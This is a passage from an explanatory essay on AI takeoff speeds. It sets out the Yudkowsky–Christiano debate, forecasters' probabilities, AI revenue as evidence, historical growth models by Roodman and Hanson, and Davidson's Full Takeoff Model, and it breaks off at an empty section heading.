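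Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to have this effect. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy accounted for the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly matter. He thought that a company about to build a world-ending AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He therefore expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission, without first passing through 30% a year.

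*AGI is not a milestone*, a much less apocalyptic essay, also separates what AI can do from what it changes. It argues that a system's impact depends greatly on the environment in which people use it, so nobody can tell on the day of release whether the system will transform the world. The essay uses this distinction to reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity can't stay in control. Slow adoption therefore supports only the part of Yudkowsky's forecast in which growth stays ordinary. The abrupt end he predicts needs a separate argument that an AI could get around the obstacles that slow everyone else.

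Christiano thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments would obstruct these industries, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Deployment also does not require many users. He imagined Google and its peers growing to 10–20% of the US economy, partly by using AI themselves.

That would still leave world output far short of doubling. If the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year, it would add about 13% over four years. AI would have to supply the other 87%, which means building almost a second world economy. Construction on this scale would need land, power and permits, even if only a few companies did it.

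Christiano considered a jump unlikely but conceded that delay could cause one. He thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. The second premise is more convincing for military power than for growth, because a government could use a powerful AI in an emergency without waiting for the whole economy to adopt it.

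The two men did find a possible early sign that would favor Christiano's view. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this could also happen under his view. But if the growth clearly came from widespread AI, and not from a rebound after a pandemic, he would accept that events looked much more like Christiano's forecast.

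### The probabilities, and what each one measures

In online comments after the debate, several participants gave probabilities, but for different events.

| Person | What the probability refers to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | fast takeoff by the doubling criterion | about 30% |
| Christiano | a world closer to the one Yudkowsky imagines | 10–20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster | fast takeoff in an intuitive sense | 70% |
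| Daniel Kokotajlo | fast takeoff by the doubling criterion | about 85% |

Christiano's two figures differ because his test also counts much less abrupt futures as fast. Kokotajlo's figures differ in the other direction. He gave a probability of at least 15% to futures that would not feel like a fast takeoff but would count as one based on how world output grows.

Yudkowsky did not give a number himself, but when his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky would consider a slow takeoff "far less than 30% likely", Yudkowsky replied "Affirmed." Another commenter then guessed that Yudkowsky's position was 5% slow, 80% fast and 15% something else.

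Bensinger argued that a slow takeoff needs many things to go right. AI has to become powerful enough to double world output without leading to superintelligence within four years. People have to choose to build it, use it across the economy and get permission to do so. If five independent conditions each had a 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But these conditions are not independent. An AI that could double world output would be worth so much money that developers would have a strong incentive to build it, companies to use it and at least some governments to allow it. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes a slow takeoff look less likely than it is.

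According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users put the chance of slow takeoff, as defined by the doubling criterion, at 69% in 2022, down about four points since the debate. Alexander took the drop as a sign that Yudkowsky had won some people over.

The debate also led to one forecast that could be checked within a few years. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano started at 4% and later settled on 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky made the better forecast. This counts somewhat against Christiano's sense of how quickly AI advances, but it is only weak evidence about growth, because he had written in advance that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

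### AI revenue as evidence

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI's revenue to test the two views before takeoff. On the slow view, general-purpose AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they earn less, but its supporters rarely say how much less. Christiano suggested a range from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each tenfold step.

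The range has six such steps. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six are ruled out. Revenue had a four-in-six chance of getting that far before a fast takeoff and was certain to before a slow one, so the odds shift towards slow by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. The last column below applies this to Christiano's earlier 30% as an illustration.

| Yearly revenue reached without a takeoff | Share of the fast-takeoff range used up | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | A 30% chance of fast takeoff becomes |
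|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 22% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 18% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 12.5% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 7% |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and would grow to $10 billion in another two or three years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $20 billion, which gives a factor of 2.2. The total for the whole industry in late 2026 makes little difference to the argument, since the factor would be 2.6 at $50 billion and 3.5 at $200 billion.

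The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a fast takeoff, rejected the starting range. He believed that the AI systems of 2023 were not early versions of the kind that would cause a takeoff, so his view implied nothing about their revenue. People spend about $60 billion a year on translation, and it had been clear for decades that software could do some of that work. He argued that nobody should have been surprised when AI revenue passed $1 billion.

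Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect the earlier systems to stop short of transforming the economy. Their revenue must then level off somewhere, and he asked why $1 trillion should be possible and $10 trillion impossible. He made an exception for people who think the decisive kind of AI will arrive very soon, since they can say that earlier systems won't have time to earn that much.

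Byrnes's objection makes the evidence much weaker. If the fast-takeoff range starts at $10 billion instead of $10 million, revenue of $20 billion shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1, and revenue of $100 billion by only 1.5. Revenue would then have to reach the trillions to be strong evidence.

The growth rate of AI revenue is less favourable to Christiano than its level. Revenue that goes from $1 billion to $10 billion in three years multiplies by about 2.2 each year, and in two years by about 3.2 each year. In the simple economy described earlier, slow takeoff becomes fast when the annual growth factor reaches 3.2. If AI revenue kept growing at the faster rate until it rivalled the rest of the economy, it would rise smoothly through every level on Christiano's scale but only just pass his test.

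## What economic history says about sudden accelerations

AI revenue goes back only a few years, but data on world output covers a far longer period, including two lasting changes in the pace of growth, the start of farming and the industrial revolution. That record can show whether the economy has ever sped up as abruptly as a fast takeoff requires.

### The search for precedents

AI Impacts looked for sudden accelerations in Wikipedia's estimates of world output. For each date, its researchers calculated the number of years, n, that output had taken to double. They then checked whether an earlier doubling, completed before this one began, had taken 4n years or less. When n is 1, this is Christiano's test. Larger values of n apply the same four-to-one standard to economies that grow more slowly.

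They found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. Just before this period, growth was so slow that a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

The second exception roughly coincides with the beginning of farming, in about 9000 BC. The industrial revolution is not an exception. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 comes close to being one, since output had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

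The figures behind both exceptions are weak. Most of Wikipedia's numbers come from a series that the economist Bradford DeLong published in 1998. Newberry (2023) traces its sources in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* DeLong took population figures from the economist Michael Kremer and estimated early incomes by working backwards from the relation between population and income in the last two centuries. Kremer had taken most of his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on the density of present-day gorilla populations. Newberry calls the method behind all such series "educated guess-work". Later series mostly adjust earlier ones, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

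The first exception would disappear if output in 4000 BC were only 26% higher than estimated. If output grew steadily between 10,000 and 4000 BC, the current estimates imply that it rose 1.59-fold in the last 4,000 of those years. With the higher figure, it would have doubled in that time, and the next doubling would have followed a slower one, as the test requires. Removing the exception at the start of farming would take a larger error, of about 50%.

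### Past doubling times

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* compares doubling times since 5000 BC, using a series that the economist David Roodman assembled. The last column gives Davidson's ratios, and a value above 1 means growth sped up.

| Period | Doubling time | Ratio to the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 200 BC to AD 1100 | 1,055 years | 0.5 |
| 1100 to 1500 | 539 years | 2.0 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 223 years | 2.4 |
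| 1820 to 1870 | 83 years | 2.7 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 33 years | 2.5 |
| 1913 to 1940 | 31 years | 1.1 |
| 1940 to 1962 | 26 years | 1.2 |
| 1962 to 1977 | 15 years | 1.7 |
| 1977 to 2000 | 23 years | 0.7 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 19 years | 1.2 |

Before 1100 the ratios show no steady trend. Between 1100 and 1913 they lie between about 2 and 3, and since then they have all been below 2. The last three doublings took 15, 23 and 19 years, so they are no longer getting steadily shorter. No ratio in the series reaches 4, but the series begins too late to include the start of farming.

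The rows are periods between dates with available figures, and some are not full doublings. Output grew only about 1.5-fold between 1820 and 1870, for example. This matters for the industrial revolution because, if growth was steady within each period, the doubling before 1870 took about 139 years and the one after it took 33. That ratio of 4.2 would make the late nineteenth century a third exception.

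The industrial revolution probably met the four-to-one standard, because growth between 1500 and 1820 was not steady. Christiano's 2017 post on hyperbolic growth uses DeLong's figures to list doublings of 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, ending in 1570, 1765, 1860 and 1900. The largest ratio between consecutive doublings is 3, which is close enough to four that better data could change the answer.

### Extending a smooth acceleration

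Christiano's list of doublings starts with one that took 1,000 years. Seven steps later, it reaches one that took 15 years and ended in 1975. On average, each doubling in that span took 1.8 times as long as the next. His forecast that each doubling will take about half as long as the last roughly continues this average, and it leads to a slow takeoff.

Roodman fitted a statistical model to the record instead of reading the ratio off a list. In his model, the growth rate has three parts:

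growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y and B mean the same as in the equation for smooth hyperbolic paths, and s and δ are constants. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars. A shock changes all later growth because it changes the size of the economy from which that growth starts.

The reason to expect B to be positive is that people can share ideas without using them up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, as a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to four. The economy can then invest four times as much, which triples every input in the next generation and raises output to 36. Growth speeds up because the economy invests its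 output in every input, including technology.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data going back to 10,000 BC. On a smooth hyperbolic path with this B, each doubling takes 1/2^0.55, or about 68%, as long as the last. A smooth path fails the doubling criterion only if B is above 2, far higher than this estimate. With B at 0.55, growth would take about 27 years to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

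Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range does not account for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, simulated output collapsed instead of exploding.

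The date is doubtful because it implies that the economy is already growing faster than it is. On a smooth hyperbolic path, output becomes infinite after 1/(B · g) years, where g is the current growth rate. With B at 0.55, a wait of 28 years implies current growth of about 6.5% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3%, the same exponent gives a wait of about 60 years, or a date around 2080. Davidson made a similar correction to the full model, whose median date for growth of 30% a year was 2043. Starting the model from growth of 3.5% moved that date to about 2075, and starting it from 2% moved it to 2110 or later.

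Roodman also tested whether the industrial revolution fits a smooth trend. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated this for later dates, each time including all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 it has been unusually low. Growth therefore accelerated faster in the nineteenth century than the long-run average suggests, which agrees with the ratios of 2.4 to 2.7 in Davidson's table. A takeoff with an average ratio of 1.46 could still include much sharper accelerations.

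### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as long periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, with rare jumps between them. A new mode starts as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest, so total growth speeds up only when that part has become large. In a 2000 revision, Hanson preferred a version of the model with three modes.

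| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The present doubling time is longer than 6.3 years because, in this model, the change from farming to industry is still under way. Hanson combines an old mode with output x and a new one with output y by the formula

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

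If the parameter a is 1, the outputs of the old and new growth modes add up. A larger a makes the switch between them sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. The change to farming was sharper because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming released workers for factories.

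Each new growth mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson later gave jumps of 60-fold to 250-fold and a new doubling time of a week to a month in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Dividing the present doubling time of about 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, but both ranges are well under a year, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the test.

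Such a jump would almost certainly fail the test. Suppose the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and arrives as gradually as industry did (a = 0.094), in an economy that doubles every 15 years. By Hanson's formula, the extra growth from the new mode becomes about 4.4 times as large each year. In the four years before the first one-year doubling, output grows by about 5%, 6%, 8.5% and 22%, reaching about 1.5 times its starting level, well short of a doubling. If the new mode arrived as sharply as farming did, there would be even less warning.

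The acceleration is abrupt because the new part of the economy grows so fast by itself. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that the slow growth of the human workforce limits economic growth. Machines that replace almost all workers would remove this limit, even if they were no better than people at designing their successors.

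Christiano accepts that a small, fast-growing sector can overtake a slow-growing economy, and thinks something like this may have happened with farming. In the discussion below Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. He considers this unlikely to produce a fast takeoff. He and Hanson therefore disagree more about whether an automated economy would double in a year or in a few weeks than about the pattern of past growth.

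### Which pattern fits better

Hanson's model with three modes misses the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola. This comparison overstates the advantage of Hanson's model, because that model has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three, while the series contains only 54 data points, many of them guesses. The hyperbola also leaves out random shocks, which Roodman's model includes.

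Forecasts are a stricter check. Using only data up to 1900, an earlier form of Hanson's model, which adds four exponential terms, predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The form he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth. The preferred form also fits recent growth poorly. If farming and industry contributed equally in 2020, output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by then, but its latest doubling took 19 years.

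The projection of the next jump is weaker still, because it generalizes from two or three past jumps. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky finds no very strong reason why the modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. He points out that another large increase in growth is possible this century whether past growth came in separate modes or accelerated smoothly.

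### Garfinkel's doubts

Garfinkel questions whether there was any long acceleration to extrapolate. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

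An equation like Roodman's, fitted to population data from before about 1750, gives an exponent that is not clearly above zero. Including the industrial revolution makes the exponent positive, but so would any permanent rise in the growth rate. For example, a population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year would produce a positive exponent, although its growth rate changed only once. Roodman's exponent (B = 0.55) is therefore weak evidence that growth rose gradually over thousands of years.

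Christiano replied that if output grew five-fold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which nobody believes. Growth must therefore have sped up well before industrialization. But he conceded that this depends on the figure for AD 1. If output only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives about 60-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. He agreed that not much could be concluded from the data for AD 1 to 1500.

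He still preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than a series of modes, and because growth since 1500, the period with the best data, rose over several centuries instead of jumping. Garfinkel answered that a single transition could also take a few centuries, especially as new methods spread unevenly between countries. The post-1500 data don't show which description is right.

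Garfinkel's other objection is to the link from population to innovation. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the cycle speeds up. Garfinkel found that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its main parameters comes from more recent data. He also thinks the model exaggerates innovation's role before modern times. Early farming societies could grow by clearing more land, keeping more animals and spreading existing crops, and none of this requires a growing supply of new ideas.

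This objection weakens forecasts that growth will accelerate more than it weakens forecasts that the acceleration will be gradual. If the industrial revolution was a single event with its own causes, there is less reason to expect another one. But it still unfolded over doublings that took 200, 100 and 40 years, so it is still an example of a slow transition.

### The slowdown since about 1960

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the time output took to double was shrinking towards zero. According to Scott Alexander's *1960*, an economist at almost any point in history could have extended the trend and predicted infinite output within a century or two of the early twenty-first century. The trend then broke. If each doubling after the 15-year one that ended in 1977 had taken half as long as the last, output would have become infinite in 1992. If doubling times had instead shrunk by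 a factor of 1.46 each time, which is Roodman's ratio, the date would have been 2009.

Christiano did not think the slowdown meant much. Measured in doublings of output instead of years, forty years of slower growth are only about two doublings, and earlier accelerations also paused. One reader, also counting in doublings, objected that world output had doubled about three times since 1965 yet was growing more slowly than at the start. Apart from brief fluctuations, the reader could find no earlier case in which growth was slower after three doublings. Davidson's table contains one possible case, the slow growth of the millennium before 1100, but figures from that period are too poor to settle the question.

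A more specific explanation is that population growth has slowed. It peaked at 2.1% a year worldwide in 1968 and has since fallen by half. For most of history, more output meant more surviving children, and so more people to have ideas, which raised output further. In rich countries, higher incomes now go together with smaller families, which breaks this cycle. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that if growth used to rise because population rose, we should expect a profound slowdown unless machine intelligence can replace human labour.

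AI could restore the cycle because output can buy more computers, and computers can do research. Davidson concludes that Roodman's model describes how an economy behaves once its supply of workers depends on its output. The model can't predict when AI will bring that condition back, so its date of 2047 is not evidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

In the United States, income per person grew by a steady 1.7% or so a year from the 1820s to the 2010s, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman regards this steadiness as the real puzzle, since standard theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. It also gives forecasters a reason for caution, because two centuries of new technologies, including electricity and computers, did not noticeably change the growth rate of income per person in the leading economy.

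### History as a starting point

One of the two large transitions was probably sudden, and the other probably wasn't. Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that either a fast or a slow takeoff would have a precedent.

Counting doublings gives a slightly larger sample. In Roodman's series, output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is about 15 doublings, and two of them may have been exceptions to the four-to-one standard. Reducing the present doubling time of about 19 years to one year would take a little over four halvings. If each halving had a 2-in-15 chance of being an exception, the chance of at least one exception in four halvings would be 44%. If the two ancient exceptions were one event, or if one is an error in the data, the chance falls to 24%.

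These figures are based on the assumptions that a takeoff happens and that the steps are independent. They also include jumps anywhere on the way to yearly doubling, although a jump from a doubling time of 19 years to one of 4 would not necessarily make the economy fail the main test. They are still a reasonable starting point before considering how AI works, and they suggest that a slow takeoff is somewhat more likely than a fast one, though a fast one is a substantial possibility. Christiano's estimate of about 30% for a fast takeoff is in the same range.

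Economic history is much less useful for judging a takeoff that lasts only weeks. The shortest doubling in the record took 15 years, about 400 times longer than Hanson's projected doubling time of about two weeks. His projection is based on the size of two earlier jumps in the growth rate, and the estimate for one of them depends on Stone Age population estimates.

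## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: from 20% to 100% of tasks

In 2023 Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation that estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. It centers on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. Past growth rates don't measure this or any other aspect of how AI works.

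A cognitive task is any work that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out why a boiler has failed, but not turning the spanner. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably automate it within a year by making that a priority, and if the world has enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Organisations may not actually automate these tasks, so the model describes capability takeoff.

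In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that automating 20% of tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so a fifth of their pay is about $10 trillion. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A 5% starting point could be reached through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

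### The effective compute gap

Davidson assumes that a large enough number of arithmetic operations could have trained artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the algorithms of 2020, and his best guess is 10^36. AGI here means AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a professional. He adapted this estimate from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who drew on comparisons with biology. The largest training run he knew of had used about 3 × 10^24 operations.

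Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It includes algorithms because better ones get the same result from fewer operations, just as extra hardware allows more operations. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10^32 operations of effective compute, and that AGI needs 10,000 times as much. He thinks this ratio, the effective compute gap, could plausibly be from 10 to 100,000,000.

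| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Even a 300-fold enlargement of the best AI of 2022 would probably not reach 20% of tasks | under 1 billion |
| GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and crossing the gap may take two more steps of that size | about 100,000 |
| Some tasks may need training in which AI works for a month, not ten seconds, before it learns whether it did well | over 100,000 |
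| People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a tenfold larger brain might add 120 points | about 100 |
| Handing over part of a job is nearly as hard as handing over all of it | smaller than otherwise |

The estimate from brain size is 100 because a model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much training data. The estimate treats intelligence as a single scale. This suits people better than AI, which already beats every human at Go but fails at things a child can do. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee's comments on Davidson's draft, objects that such evidence gives only a lower limit on the gap because it ignores how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. Several lower limits should be combined by taking the largest, but the referee thought Davidson had averaged them. On this view, the gap is probably wider than 10,000 and takeoff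 slower.

Davidson accepts the point about uneven abilities, and in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) it is his main reason for giving a 40% chance to a takeoff of more than five years. The gap is one of the most important inputs, and the evidence for its size is weak.

### Crossing the gap without help from AI

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

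effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expects all three to grow faster after a "wake-up", when investors and governments recognise what AI is worth. He places the wake-up at the point where AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks.

- **Spending.** The world's spending on AI chips doubles every three years. The share of those chips that goes into the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling.
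- **Hardware.** Each doubling of cumulative research spending has brought about five doublings in operations per dollar. After the wake-up, operations per dollar double every three years at first and then faster.
- **Algorithms.** Each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings in efficiency, so r is 1.25. Efficiency then doubles every 2.2 years.

Together these multiply effective compute by about 5 a year at first, and by about 2.5 a year once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the chips. Growth averages about 3.2-fold a year over the whole gap, which covers a factor of 10,000 in eight years. A 100-fold gap would take only two or three years, because the rising share of chips would cover one of its two factors of ten. Most of the very short takeoffs in Davidson's results come from small gaps that developers cross by quickly buying or diverting more chips.

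### Three production functions

The eight-year figure assumes that people use AI only for demonstrations. The full model adds the work that AI does. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three production functions, which are formulas for how much output a given set of inputs yields. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, capital and the effective compute available for running AI workers. In software research, the capital is computing power for experiments.

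The simulation repeats the same steps for each short interval of time:

1. The effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do.
2. AI takes over those tasks, and people move to the remaining ones.
3. The production functions give the amount of goods produced and research done.
4. The research improves chips and algorithms, and the extra output pays for more chips, which together set the size of the next training run.

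Population and general productivity follow fixed trends outside this loop.

The three inputs substitute imperfectly for one another, and so do different tasks. A hundred times as much programming can't fully make up for a shortage of chip designers. Economists describe this with a CES function (constant elasticity of substitution). With capital left out and all tasks equally important, it is

Y = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

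where y is the output of a single task and Y is total output. If ρ (rho) is 1, outputs simply add up. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest task limits the total. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

Suppose AI has automated a fraction a of the tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, so human output on each of those rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a). If AI raises output on each automated task by the same factor, total output rises by that factor too. If AI output on the automated tasks is unlimited, their terms in the average approach zero, because output is raised to a negative power. Total output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a)^(1 − 1/ρ). The exponent is 3 when ρ is −0.5.

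| Share of tasks automated | Increase if AI keeps pace with people | Increase if AI labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The last column reflects the Baumol effect, which economists often say models of automation overlook. When some tasks become cheap and plentiful, the others absorb a growing share of spending and hold back total output. Because the CES function includes this effect, unlimited AI labour on a fifth of the tasks less than doubles output. The strength of the effect is a guess, though. With ρ at −1, the exponent is 2, and automating half the tasks could raise output at most 4-fold instead of 8-fold.

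### A run by hand

A simplified run shows how this shortens takeoff. Suppose the gap of 10,000 is split into four steps, each a factor of ten, and each step lets AI do another 20% of tasks. Without AI's help, each step would take two years. With it, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so each step takes two years multiplied by the average share of tasks that people still do during that step.

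| Tasks AI can do | Time without AI's help | Average share left to people | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 years | 70% | 1.4 years |
| 40% to 60% | 2 years | 50% | 1.0 years |
| 60% to 80% | 2 years | 30% | 0.6 years |
| 80% to 100% | 2 years | 10% | 0.2 years |
| Whole gap | 8 years | | 3.2 years |

Takeoff shortens by a factor of 2.5, and the last fifth of the tasks takes about ten weeks. Davidson's own simplified version gives the same factor, and simulations with the full model give roughly the same.

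The hand calculation leaves out some important effects that would shorten the crossing and others that would lengthen it. AI workers would soon outnumber people, and if their labour were unlimited from the start, the speed-up would follow the last column of the earlier table and the crossing would take about one year. But faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and factories can't expand chip production as quickly as software can improve.

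The estimate also depends heavily on the arbitrary starting point. Counting from 50% instead of 20% cuts it from 3.2 years to 1.25. Davidson expects AI to automate its own research before most other work, which would also shorten takeoff. If AI could already do 40% of research tasks when it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, and its share of research then rose steadily to 100%, takeoff would take 2.4 years.

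### What the simulations give

The estimate changed several times as Davidson added detail to the model.

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | about 8 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, without automation | about 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, with automation | about 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary | about 3 years |

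The first increase comes from delays and bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out. For the last row, Davidson used a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. He redrew the inputs whenever they implied that existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many combinations of low training requirements and wide gaps, and reduced the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

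The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045. The Open Philanthropy summary gives 2.9 years and 2043. These differences are small compared with the spread of the results, shown here for two typical training requirements using the summary's figures.

| | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
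| 20th percentile | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th percentile | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Median date for AGI | 2043 | 2033 |

Takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to train, for two reasons. The gap has to fit between today's AI and AGI, so a lower training requirement for AGI limits how wide the gap can be. The largest training run would also use a smaller share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so developers could still increase that share quickly.

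Davidson argues that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. In the model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years. A government might therefore have to choose between an early AGI with a long transition and a later one with a short transition.

### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson adjusted the model's results, which gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff in under one year. He added roughly ten percentage points to that chance, mainly because AI might make a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also lengthened takeoff in general by about 30%, to allow for the time needed to gather data, put AI to work in research and move people to new tasks. All his figures are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

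| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in AI research only | All cognitive tasks, if the median requirement is 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | | |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower in the third column because it is measured from an earlier starting point. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may have been speeding up its own development for some time.

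Davidson called these probabilities "not robust", especially the three-month figure. The model supports his 25% for a takeoff under one year better than his 10% for one under three months. Even the fastest 1% of its runs took about 0.3 years, so nearly all of that 10% comes from his judgement about sudden jumps in progress. He put the chance of a substantial jump around human level at only about 6%, defining substantial as more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, all at once.

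Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but disagreed that this would make it slow. Assuming no sudden jumps, he gave takeoff a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and a 60% chance of lasting less than five years. These estimates only cover the period up to AGI. He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than another year unless people chose to slow down.

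### How this relates to the doubling criterion

Davidson's probabilities are about what AI could do rather than world output, which Christiano's test uses. Davidson's forecast for output in the *Takeoff speeds report* fits successive doublings that take 20, 6.7, 1.7 and 0.9 years. The doubling time falls by a factor of 3 or 4 twice, then by a factor slightly below 2. On this path, output grows about 2.4-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

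A ratio above 8 can occur with or without a fast takeoff, so his probability of more than 20% for such a ratio isn't a probability of fast takeoff. Doublings of 20, 9 and 1 years fail the test, because output grows only about 1.4-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling. Doublings of 20, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 years pass it, even though the first ratio is above 8, because output doubles in 2.4 years before any one-year doubling begins. That path fails only the companion test, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

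The simulations are closer to the boundary. The Open Philanthropy summary gives the median doubling time of world output at several dates before full automation becomes possible.

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

If growth accelerates smoothly between these dates, output grows about 1.8-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, which narrowly counts as fast. A small change in the inputs would reverse the result. The medians also come from different runs, and Davidson considers the growth rates too high because the model assumes that businesses adopt AI without delay. The model's typical takeoff of about three years is therefore close to the line between slow and fast and doesn't clearly support either Christiano or Yudkowsky.

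### Which tasks count

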